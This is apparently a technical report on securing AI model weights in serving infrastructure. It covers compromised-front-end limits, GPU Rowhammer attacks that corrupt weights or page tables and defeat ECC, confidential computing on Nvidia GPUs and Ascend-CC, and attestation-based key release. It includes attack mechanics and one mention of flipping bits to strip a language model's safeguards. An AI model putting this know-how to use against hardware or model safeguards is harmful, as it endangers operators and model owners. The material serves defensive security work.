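The following design assumes that an attacker will eventually take over the web front end. It uses separate machines in the access, computing and management zones that Guo and Tomlinson describe.

1. The front end runs in the access zone on machines without accelerators, weights or storage credentials. It can send the scheduler only two commands, one to start a request and one to cancel it. Both use a data-only format with fixed fields.
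2. The scheduler checks the customer's signed login token and usage limit, then forwards the request. It does not rely on the front end's word for who the customer is.
3. The serving process runs in the computing zone, in a virtual machine with whole GPUs. It accepts requests only from the scheduler and cannot open connections to the internet.
4. A separate loader reads the weights from storage at start-up and passes them to the serving process. It then gives up its storage credential before the first request arrives.
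5. Commands to load, replace or copy a model work only from the management zone. Replacing a model also needs a person's approval, which Guo and Tomlinson recommend for critical actions.

An attacker who controls the front end would then face these limits:

| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Request answers from the model | Works, up to the limits of the customers whose tokens the attacker has |
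| Read prompts and answers passing through the front end | Works |
| Open the weight files | Fails, because the front end has no connection to storage |
| Use a function that copies weights between servers | Fails, because only the management zone can reach it |
| Send a malicious pickle message | Fails, because the scheduler accepts only plain data |
| Connect directly to a serving process | Fails, because it accepts only the scheduler |

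The attacker can still use the answers to train an imitation of the model, and usage limits only slow this down. A request that follows all the rules may also exploit a flaw in the serving process. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes such a flaw in vLLM, where an invalid image triggered an error message containing a memory address. The address cut the number of guesses needed to find the program's code or data from four billion to about eight. Combined with a separate flaw in an image decoder, this could let the attacker run code. Version 0.14.1 fixes the leak.

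The operator can reduce this risk by decoding images in a separate process that has no access to the weights or GPU, then passing only the pixels to the serving process. Error messages to customers should also leave out internal details, because such details contributed to both the vLLM and Triton attacks. An attacker who still gets into the serving process can read the weights, because the process needs them to run the model. The block on internet connections would stop a direct upload, but the attacker could still hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers.

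## Bit flips in accelerator memory

The defences described so far assume that memory keeps the values software writes to it. An attack called Rowhammer breaks this assumption. The attacker's program repeatedly accesses its own memory, and this changes bits in memory that belongs to someone else. Access rules do not prevent the attack, because they allow a program to access its own memory.

### How accessing one row changes another

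Accelerator memory, like a server's ordinary memory, is DRAM. It stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells form rows grouped into banks. To access any part of a row, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The chip refreshes every row at regular intervals to restore its charge. If enough activations happen between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip.

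In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured these limits on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds. In that time, a program could make about 393,000 activations in one bank, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row.

Memory chips have a built-in defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000 it appears to track only 16 rows per bank, so an attacker who accesses more rows can overwhelm it.

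### What one bit does to a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For most positive numbers:

value = 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

| Bit that flips | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01110 = 14 | 0 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 01110 = 14 | 1 | About 0.5005 |
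| Top exponent bit | 11110 = 30 | 0 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |

The change to the fraction would hardly affect the model. The change to the exponent makes the weight 65,536 times larger, so it overwhelms the other weights in the same calculation. Most weights are vulnerable to this because they are smaller than 2, and every number smaller than 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. The same flip in that format turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

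### GPUHammer's eight flips

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the A6000. The card has 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of memory in chips around the processor rather than in the processor's package. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues tested four banks for 30 hours each and found eight bit flips, at least one in every bank.

They then used four of these flips against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker could influence where the victim's weights went in memory. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. One of them cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit fraction bits and had almost no effect.

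Each accuracy figure is the worst result from 50 attempts on that model, each aimed at a different weight. On average, it took eight attempts to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy. None of the eight bit flips was in the right position to do the same to 32-bit weights.

An operator who asked the model a few test questions would notice this sabotage. A subtler change would need several flips in chosen places. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) cites earlier work that removed a language model's safeguards with at most 25 chosen flips.

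### From GPU memory to control of the host

In 2026, researchers shifted their attacks from weights to the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones. Page tables also keep programs out of each other's memory, in the same way that an IOMMU's tables restrict devices. The GPU stores its page tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to physical page 40, or 101000 in binary. If the second bit from the left flips, the entry will point to page 56, or 111000. If page 56 holds page tables, the attacker's program can rewrite them and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

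Two independent teams published attacks of this kind in April. GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page tables, and GeForge corrupts the level above it. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. Both attacks then took over the host by making the GPU read and write host memory through DMA. This required the IOMMU to be off, which *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes as the default in firmware settings. Andrew Kwong, who co-wrote GDDRHammer, said in *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) that defences for CPU memory are insufficient if they do not also cover GPU memory.

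GPUBreach took over the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU lets the GPU write to a few areas of host memory that Nvidia's driver uses to receive the GPU's messages. The driver used a length given in those messages without checking it. An attacker who controlled the GPU's memory could therefore gain administrator rights by making the driver overwrite other parts of the kernel's memory.

Before reaching the host, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights and another program's secret cryptographic keys out of GPU memory. They also reduced image models' accuracy to zero by altering one branch in Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, without changing the weights.

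| Attack | Cards | Error correction | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, through a silent error | RTX A6000 | On | On | Control of the host |
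| GPUThor, through a detected error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Control of the host |

All of these attackers could run their own programs on the GPU. A customer who only sends prompts to a model normally cannot, but someone who rents GPU time or takes over a serving process can.

### Why three flips defeat error correction

In July 2025, Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. The type on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. It works because any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places. In a toy version, the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111, and the memory originally holds 0000.

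| Flips | Pattern in memory | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000, the nearest valid pattern |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid patterns are equally near |
| 3 | 0111 | "Corrects" it to 1111, which is wrong |

With three flips, the decoder completes the damage and counts it as a successful repair.

Attacks that cause only a few scattered flips rarely put two in the same block, so ECC stopped GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more flips. With ECC off, the researchers tested four banks on each of four Nvidia Ampere cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. These included 387 cases of two flips in one 16-byte block and two cases of three, both on the A5000.

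They tested ECC only on the A6000. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one an hour, and one silent error in which ECC changed a fourth bit. They estimate that the A5000 would have a detected error every 20 minutes, but the cloud provider they rented that card from did not let customers turn ECC on.

A detected error stops every program on these cards until someone resets the GPU. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, the average in earlier research, an attacker could keep an A6000 server out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The attack can also make a healthy card look defective. After nine detected errors in one memory bank, which took less than 18 hours to produce, the A6000 reported a fault that qualifies it for replacement under Nvidia's policy.

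The silent error let the researchers take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They could also exploit detected errors, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops it, long enough for a program to use the corrupted page table. The GPUBreach method needs more time than that, so they could take over the host through a detected error only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable.

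The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives control of the host on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. On the other three, it demonstrates takeover with ECC off and reports enough double flips to suggest that ECC would not fully protect them.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. With ECC off, GPUThor needed about a minute to find a usable flip and gain control. With it on, the search took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. An administrator could notice the rise in corrected errors during those days. Lin and colleagues warn that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so monitoring software should raise an alarm early.

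ECC on the A6000 takes about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB of 48 GB, and slowed the machine-learning programs in the GPUHammer tests by 3% to 10%. GPUBreach found that two cloud providers left it off by default. Leaving it off is a poor trade on any card that runs other people's programs, because GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach need only single flips, which ECC corrects.

Nvidia learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers to wait until 25 August before publishing. The Next Web reports that Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August and that the exploit code will become public on 15 November.

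### Data centre cards with HBM

The largest models run on accelerators with HBM, and none of these studies caused a flip in HBM. GPUHammer found none on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30. GPUThor also found none on several cards with other kinds of graphics memory, including the A10, L4 and L40, which Nvidia sells for data centres. Each of these GPUThor tests covered 1 GB of memory.

HBM chips may have shown no flips because they need more activations, have better defences against Rowhammer or hide the flips. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a set of answers from the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, says that error correction inside the memory chips of the A100 and H100 probably masks single flips. A pattern that caused several flips in one block might get past the error correction, as GPUThor did on the A6000.

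Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM too. Earlier researchers connected HBM2 chips to special test equipment and found that bits flipped after around 20,000 activations, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. The GPUBreach paper says Nvidia's notice suggests Rowhammer may also affect the Hopper and Blackwell generations. But the GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor papers list no tests on an H100 or a Blackwell card, so there is little direct evidence about the machines that hold the most valuable weights.

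Data centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so an attacker is less likely to crash other customers' work. This does not help against a silent error.

### Isolation and driver fixes

An attacker needs memory in the same bank as another tenant's data to flip a bit in it. MIG prevents tenants from sharing a bank by giving each one separate memory channels, and confidential computing does so by giving each customer whole GPUs. According to the GPUHammer paper, both therefore block its attack on other tenants' models.

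GPUBreach and GPUThor showed that a tenant with a whole GPU can still corrupt their own page tables and attack the host. With the IOMMU on, a separate virtual machine should confine that attack, as it would a container escape, because the GPU driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Single flips | Three flips in a block, and sometimes two | About 6% of memory and 3% to 10% of speed on the A6000 |
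| IOMMU with restricted tables | Direct access to host memory | Driver flaws and damage inside the GPU | Some transfer speed |
| Driver checks on messages from the GPU | GPUBreach's takeover of the host | Theft and tampering inside the GPU | A driver update and extra checks |
| Page tables stored away from user data | The known attacks on page tables | Flips in weights | A driver update |
| Authentication codes on page tables | Use of an altered page table | Flips in weights | New hardware |

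Only Nvidia can change how its driver checks messages and places page tables. The GPUBreach researchers confirmed the driver flaws in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and reported them on 11 November 2025. They say Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. An updated notice would not fix the driver, so operators should ask Nvidia which version checks the message length.

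Operators can also turn off unified virtual memory, which lets the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses. GPUBreach depends on this feature, but some applications also need it. A more complete fix would count the activations of every row and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. The DDR5 standard for ordinary memory includes such a method, but owners cannot add it to cards they already have.

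### Checking weights while a model runs

Most of these defences do not help once a weight has changed. To find and correct changed weights, the operator can record a hash of each block of weights when the model loads, recompute the hashes regularly and reload any block that no longer matches. Suppose a model takes up 40 GB and the GPU can read 700 GB a second from memory. Reading all the weights would take about 0.06 seconds, so a check every minute would use about 0.1% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. Computing the hashes would take additional time.

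A test that takes less compute looks for weights outside the range their layer had at loading. If every weight in a layer was between −1 and 1, a later value of 32,768 must be an error. This would catch GPUHammer's most damaging flips but miss an attacker's carefully chosen small change.

Both methods leave a gap between checks in which the model can give wrong answers. An attacker who controls the machine could falsify the result of a check, as with weights altered through a DPU, so the checks work best against someone who can only flip a few bits. They should also cover the program code in GPU memory, because GPUBreach's change to the matrix library would not alter any hash of the weights.

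## Confidential computing on accelerators

Whoever controls the host of an ordinary AI server can read the model's weights in host memory and as they cross the PCIe bus, and often in the accelerator too. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware encrypts data in host memory and on the way to the accelerator, and the operator's software never gets the keys. A company could then run its model in somebody else's data centre without revealing the weights to the operator.

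### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that hardware isolates from the host's operating system and administrators. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects part of a single program. AI servers use confidential virtual machines, a larger kind of TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, including its kernel. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

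The hypervisor still starts a confidential virtual machine, gives it CPU time and assigns its devices. But the CPU creates a temporary encryption key for each machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. An AES circuit in the CPU's memory controller encrypts the machine's data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. If the hypervisor reads this private memory, it gets only ciphertext. The hardware also guards against attempts to alter or remap the memory.

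Devices cannot access the virtual machine's private memory either, because the IOMMU lets them reach only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared. The virtual machine therefore encrypts data before sharing it with disks and network cards. In October 2026, researchers used a compromised DPU to change weights in host memory. This restriction should prevent that attack if the weights stay in private pages.

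Programs inside the virtual machine read plaintext and need no changes. An attacker who gets inside, for example through a flaw in the serving program, can read it too.

### Adding a GPU to the protected domain

A GPU must be trusted more than a disk because it has to compute on unencrypted weights. Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation. It works only with a confidential virtual machine, to which the hypervisor assigns one or more whole GPUs.

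When the GPU restarts in confidential mode, it sets aside most of its memory as a compute protected region. A firewall on the PCIe connection blocks the host from accessing this region and most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that configure the chip. Once a computing unit on the GPU has used the protected region, the GPU blocks that unit from accessing any memory outside the region. A program on the GPU therefore cannot copy the weights directly into unprotected memory. Data has to leave through the copy engines, which encrypt it.

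The driver inside the virtual machine then agrees on secret keys with the GPU, and the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report before sending the GPU any work. From then on, the virtual machine and the GPU form one protected domain that excludes the hypervisor, the host's operating system, PCIe and the BMC. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the BMC can read only general information about the card's health, and the GPU turns off its hardware debugging port.

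An H100 holds weights unencrypted in its HBM, where the firewall and the chip's package protect them. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts the traffic between the GPU and that memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

### The path of one block of weights

Suppose the virtual machine has received the key to an encrypted weight file. One block of that file reaches the GPU in these steps:

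1. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the block and writes it to private memory. The CPU's memory controller encrypts it again on the way, under the virtual machine's memory key.
2. To send the block to the GPU, the CPU reads it back, and the memory controller decrypts it.
3. Nvidia's software in the virtual machine encrypts the block with AES-GCM, a form of AES that adds an authentication tag. It uses a session key that it shares with one of the GPU's copy engines.
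4. The software puts the ciphertext and tag in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in shared memory.
5. The copy engine fetches both by DMA, so only ciphertext crosses PCIe.
6. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to the protected region.

| Place | State of the weights | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory | Encrypted | The virtual machine's memory key |
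| Inside the CPU | Plaintext | The CPU's isolation of virtual machines |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Encrypted, with a tag | The copy engine's session key |
| GPU's protected region | Plaintext | The PCIe firewall and the chip's package |

Results return by the same route under a different key.

Steps 3 to 6 are partly inferred, because the main driver for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs, is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw the driver fetch the copy engines' keys and call a standard encryption library, but they could not follow the data. Later evidence for the return path is stronger. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the library's decryption function processed 8.44 GiB during a transfer of 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU.

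An attacker on the host could record an encrypted message and resend it later. To prevent this, each message uses a different 96-bit number, the initialisation vector, and both sides keep count. If the attacker resends message 7 when the GPU expects message 8, the GPU uses the number for message 8, so the tag does not match and the GPU rejects the message.

The same key must never encrypt two messages with the same number, so the two sides need a new key before the numbers run out. Nvidia's software can replace keys automatically, but in August 2025 it could not do so in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Nvidia warned that an application in that mode would crash once it used up the numbers, and advised customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

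### Three kinds of engine and 44 keys

The GSP, which manages the GPU, agrees on a master secret with the driver when confidential mode starts. Both sides derive the session keys from this secret. The driver then sends encrypted management commands to the GSP, which returns encrypted replies.

SEC2 checks signed commands, decrypts data and wipes memory before the GPU releases it. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 also creates the protected region. Copy engines, which move bulk data such as weights, can both encrypt and decrypt.

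Gu and colleagues listed the keys on an H100:

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers in each direction (2), two kinds of memory error report (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | One encryption key and one signing key each for user programs, the kernel and memory wiping | 6 |
| Copy engines | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 levels of privilege (user and kernel) | 32 |
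| Total | | 44 |

Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. A key for sending data to one copy engine does not decrypt what that engine sends back. But someone who obtained the master secret could derive all 44 keys.

SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends the driver when a job finishes are unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not find out why SEC2 cannot encrypt.

### What the host can still see on an H100

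Gu and colleagues tested how well the firewall hides the GPU from an attacker who controls the host. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, then read the GPU's 16 MB register space from the host four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
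| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Any other value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |

The host needs some registers to manage the card, so a few readable fields are not necessarily a flaw. Nvidia has not published what most registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 1,042 fields reveal anything useful. A zero is also ambiguous, because the firewall returns it both for hidden registers and for addresses with no register. The scan only read registers, so it does not show which ones the host can change.

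The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What remained exposed |
|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Headers and queue positions, in plaintext |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timing that separates transfers of 4,096 bytes from those of 256 or less |
| Memory error reports | A pointer that moves when an error occurs |
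| Unified virtual memory | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | The commands, which are signed but not encrypted, and the completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the driver is closed |

The most serious finding concerns the management commands, whose contents were encrypted but whose headers sat in shared memory in plaintext. Someone who controls the host could use the headers to follow the GPU's activity and sometimes identify the type of command. They might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the queue positions, but they could not read or forge the contents.

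None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts, but weights travel by the CUDA route, the one route the researchers could not inspect. They recommend encrypting the headers and making transfer times less revealing, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. They tested only one H100, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so newer software may behave differently.

### Staging buffers and direct access

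The staging buffer is slow because the CPU has to encrypt everything in software. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a B200 at about 10 GB a second. Adding threads did not help, because only about one CPU core at a time did the encryption for each GPU. Elsewhere they report 3.5 GB a second with confidential mode and 51.6 GB without it, but they do not explain why the confidential-mode figure is lower than their other measurement.

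For a model with 1 TB of weights on eight B200s, each GPU has to load 125 GB. If all eight load at full speed, this takes 12.5 seconds at the higher rate or 36 seconds at the lower one, compared with 2.4 seconds without confidential mode. The delay hardly matters if the server then runs the model for weeks, but it matters more if the operator often switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier research in which such switches took longer in confidential mode.

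Direct access removes the buffer by letting the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory itself, once the virtual machine has checked the GPU. It combines the TDISP standard, which lets a virtual machine accept a device into its protected domain, with the IDE standard, which encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

| | Staging buffer | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| What encrypts the PCIe traffic | Software in the virtual machine, and the GPU's copy engines | Hardware at both ends of the link |
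| What the GPU can reach | Shared pages only | Private pages that the virtual machine opens to it |
| Hardware needed | Hopper or Blackwell, and a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP | Blackwell, a newer CPU with matching support, and compatible PCIe switches |

With direct access, link encryption would cover commands as well as data, so programmers would no longer have to decide which items to protect and risk missing some, as happened with the command headers. But a GPU with malicious firmware could then read private memory that a staging buffer would keep out of its reach.

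Gu and colleagues checked the release notes for Nvidia's driver 590 and found that customers could not yet use direct access. Linux added its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 tests with driver 595 still used staging buffers.

### One GPU, eight GPUs and the links between them

Whether confidential computing also encrypts the NVLink traffic between GPUs depends on their generation.

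| Mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8, with four NVLink switches | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for speed. All eight GPUs and the switches belong to one virtual machine, so other customers cannot access the links. Someone who can open the server and tap the links or switches could still read or alter the traffic. When each layer of a model is split across several GPUs, the traffic is mostly intermediate results, but it includes weights whenever software copies them between GPUs. Protected PCIe therefore suits a customer who distrusts the operator's software but trusts the people with access to the building.

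Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about when the Blackwell mode became available. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as supported, but that month's release notes still allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported a working system with eight B200s on a 590 driver, and Asad and Grunseid tested one in June 2026. For the next generation, *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among all 72 GPUs in a rack, based on Nvidia's announcement rather than a test.

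According to the forum thread, Blackwell is fast because its links have their own encryption hardware, which works at or near full speed. But Asad and Grunseid found a noticeable loss on four B200s. Transfers by the copy engines were 11% to 12% slower, and those by the computing units were about 18% slower. The delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In all-reduce, an operation that combines results from all the GPUs, speed fell from 185 to 156 GB a second, a drop of 16%, although the paper gives it as 10%.

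### Measured overhead

A running model often slows down much less, because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In the company's own tests, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, so 98% is close to the best case. Asad and Grunseid compared identical runs on one server with confidential mode on and off.

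| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
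| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same, but answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 256 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |

Nvidia sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both have an interest in low figures. Asad and Grunseid also published unfavourable results, which makes their favourable ones more credible. Many of their figures come from single runs, which they say can vary by about two percentage points. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

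Fewer figures are available for Hopper from 2025. That August, NVIDIA warned that one version of its communication library could slow applications by up to 10% in Protected PCIe mode, and said the next version fixed this.

### Why the cost varies

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. It slows the steps around it, so the loss depends on how often the software takes those steps.

Every time the CPU submits work to the GPU, the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. On one B200, this raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The added time for each step of generating text is therefore roughly:

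added time = number of submissions × 12.25 microseconds

With vLLM and a nine-billion-parameter model, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without confidential mode. vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, so at an extra 12.25 microseconds each, the formula predicts that confidential mode adds about 2.27 milliseconds, for a total of 6.78 milliseconds. The measured total was 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third.

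The added time per step is fixed, so it matters less when the GPU handles many requests at once and each step takes longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200, where the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. Software can also record a series of submissions as a CUDA graph and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4% longer with one.

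The loss of up to 39% with standard SGLang had another cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy, which cut GPU utilisation from 74% to 57%. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed almost all of the loss.

When a model runs on several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that no software patch removes. Processing a long prompt requires a lot of traffic between GPUs. If the answer is short, that traffic takes up a large share of the total time, which explains the loss of 14% with answers of 256 tokens. The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model. When two GPUs shared each attention layer of MiniMax-M2.7, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the larger Qwen3.5-397B, where each GPU did its own attention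 work, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. An operator can therefore reduce the loss by using no more GPUs than the model needs and limiting the traffic between them.

### Ascend-CC and Graphcore leave out the CPU

Nvidia's design includes the CPU, the virtual machine's kernel and the GPU driver in the trusted computing base. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can read the weights before they reach the GPU. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) designed *Ascend-CC*, a system in which users have to trust only the accelerator, and built a prototype by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU).

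The model's owner and the customer each agree on a separate key with the NPU, so neither can read the other's data. The system then works like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and the program code for each operation. The customer encrypts the prompt.
2. The untrusted host copies everything to the NPU's memory, still encrypted.
3. The host asks the NPU to run the model. The NPU first removes the host's access to that memory, using its own equivalent of an IOMMU.
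4. The NPU checks that the list of tasks matches what the owner approved.
5. Only then does it decrypt the weights and the prompt and run the model.
6. It encrypts the result with the customer's key and gives the host access to the result alone.

Step 3 must come before step 5, because the host could otherwise copy the weights as soon as the NPU had decrypted them. Step 4 prevents a composition attack in which the host adds a genuine copying task that moves weights into the output. Thiergart and colleagues name Ascend-CC as one promising defence.

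Dhar and colleagues reported slowdowns of 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% for one with eight billion, both with inputs of 2,000 tokens. These models fit on one NPU with 32 GB of memory, so the results are weak evidence about models spread over many accelerators. Users still have to trust a fair amount of software, since the NPU's firmware includes a small Linux kernel. Outside researchers could not easily have built the system, because the NPU accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.

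Graphcore, a British chipmaker, also has a confidential computing design for its IPU that does not require trusting the host. A special compiler turns the model into an encrypted program in a secure environment, and the device can load it without the host's involvement. Dhar and colleagues, most of whom worked for Huawei, object that the design needs major hardware changes and does not allow interactive use.

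| | Nvidia | Ascend-CC | Graphcore's IPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted parts of the host | CPU, virtual machine and driver | None | None |
| What encrypts weights for the accelerator | Software in the virtual machine | The model's owner | A compiler in a secure environment |
| Changes needed | Features built into Hopper and later GPUs | New firmware and drivers | New hardware and compiler |
| AI software | Mostly unchanged | PyTorch, with a modified adapter | TensorFlow, without interactive use |

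### What the threat model excludes

Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who controls the host's software, records or changes PCIe traffic, or tries to install old firmware. It does not cover denial of service. The hypervisor can always stop the virtual machine or cut the GPU's power, so confidential computing does not prevent this kind of sabotage.

It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to read HBM. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Those obstacles may be enough to stop criminals, but for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around an accelerator's computing cores and memory.

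Attacks on the CPU are a more immediate concern. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around parts of SEV-SNP and TDX, some of which require only control of the hypervisor. CPU makers have to fix such flaws with new firmware or microcode. Until the operator installs the fix, even a GPU without flaws does not protect weights that an attacker can take from the virtual machine. Physical attacks that extract a CPU's keys have the same effect.

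The threat model also excludes flaws in the serving program, and encryption hides attacks on that program from the operator's monitoring tools on the host.

Finally, the protection depends on the GPU's mode. Nvidia offers a development mode that encrypts data as usual but lets developers read performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing. A GPU in this mode accepts work without waiting for approval, but it fails attestation, so a customer who checks the attestation report before sending work will notice.

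## Attestation and the release of decryption keys

Model weights are protected only if their owner sends the decryption key to a machine that is really using confidential computing. A dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, claim that it was confidential and read the weights once the key arrived. The owner therefore asks for attestation, a signed report from the hardware that proves its identity and shows what code it has loaded. A key broker, a service that holds the key, verifies the report and releases the key only if every check succeeds. A draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, gives brokers this role so that the programs around a protected workload don't have to change.

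### One exchange, from challenge to key

Suppose a confidential virtual machine with an H100 needs the key to an encrypted weight file. A complete exchange works like this:

1. The broker sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
3. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report. The CPU's report includes the challenge and a hash of the new public key.
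4. The broker follows a chain of certificates from each signing key up to a root certificate that it already holds.
5. It asks the manufacturers whether they have revoked any of those certificates.
6. It compares the measurements in the reports, which are hashes of firmware, software and settings, with a list of approved values.
7. It encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

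The challenge prevents replay of old reports. An attacker might have recorded a genuine report before altering the machine, but the broker would reject it because it contains an earlier challenge. If the challenge is a 256-bit random number, the broker will in practice never send the same one twice.

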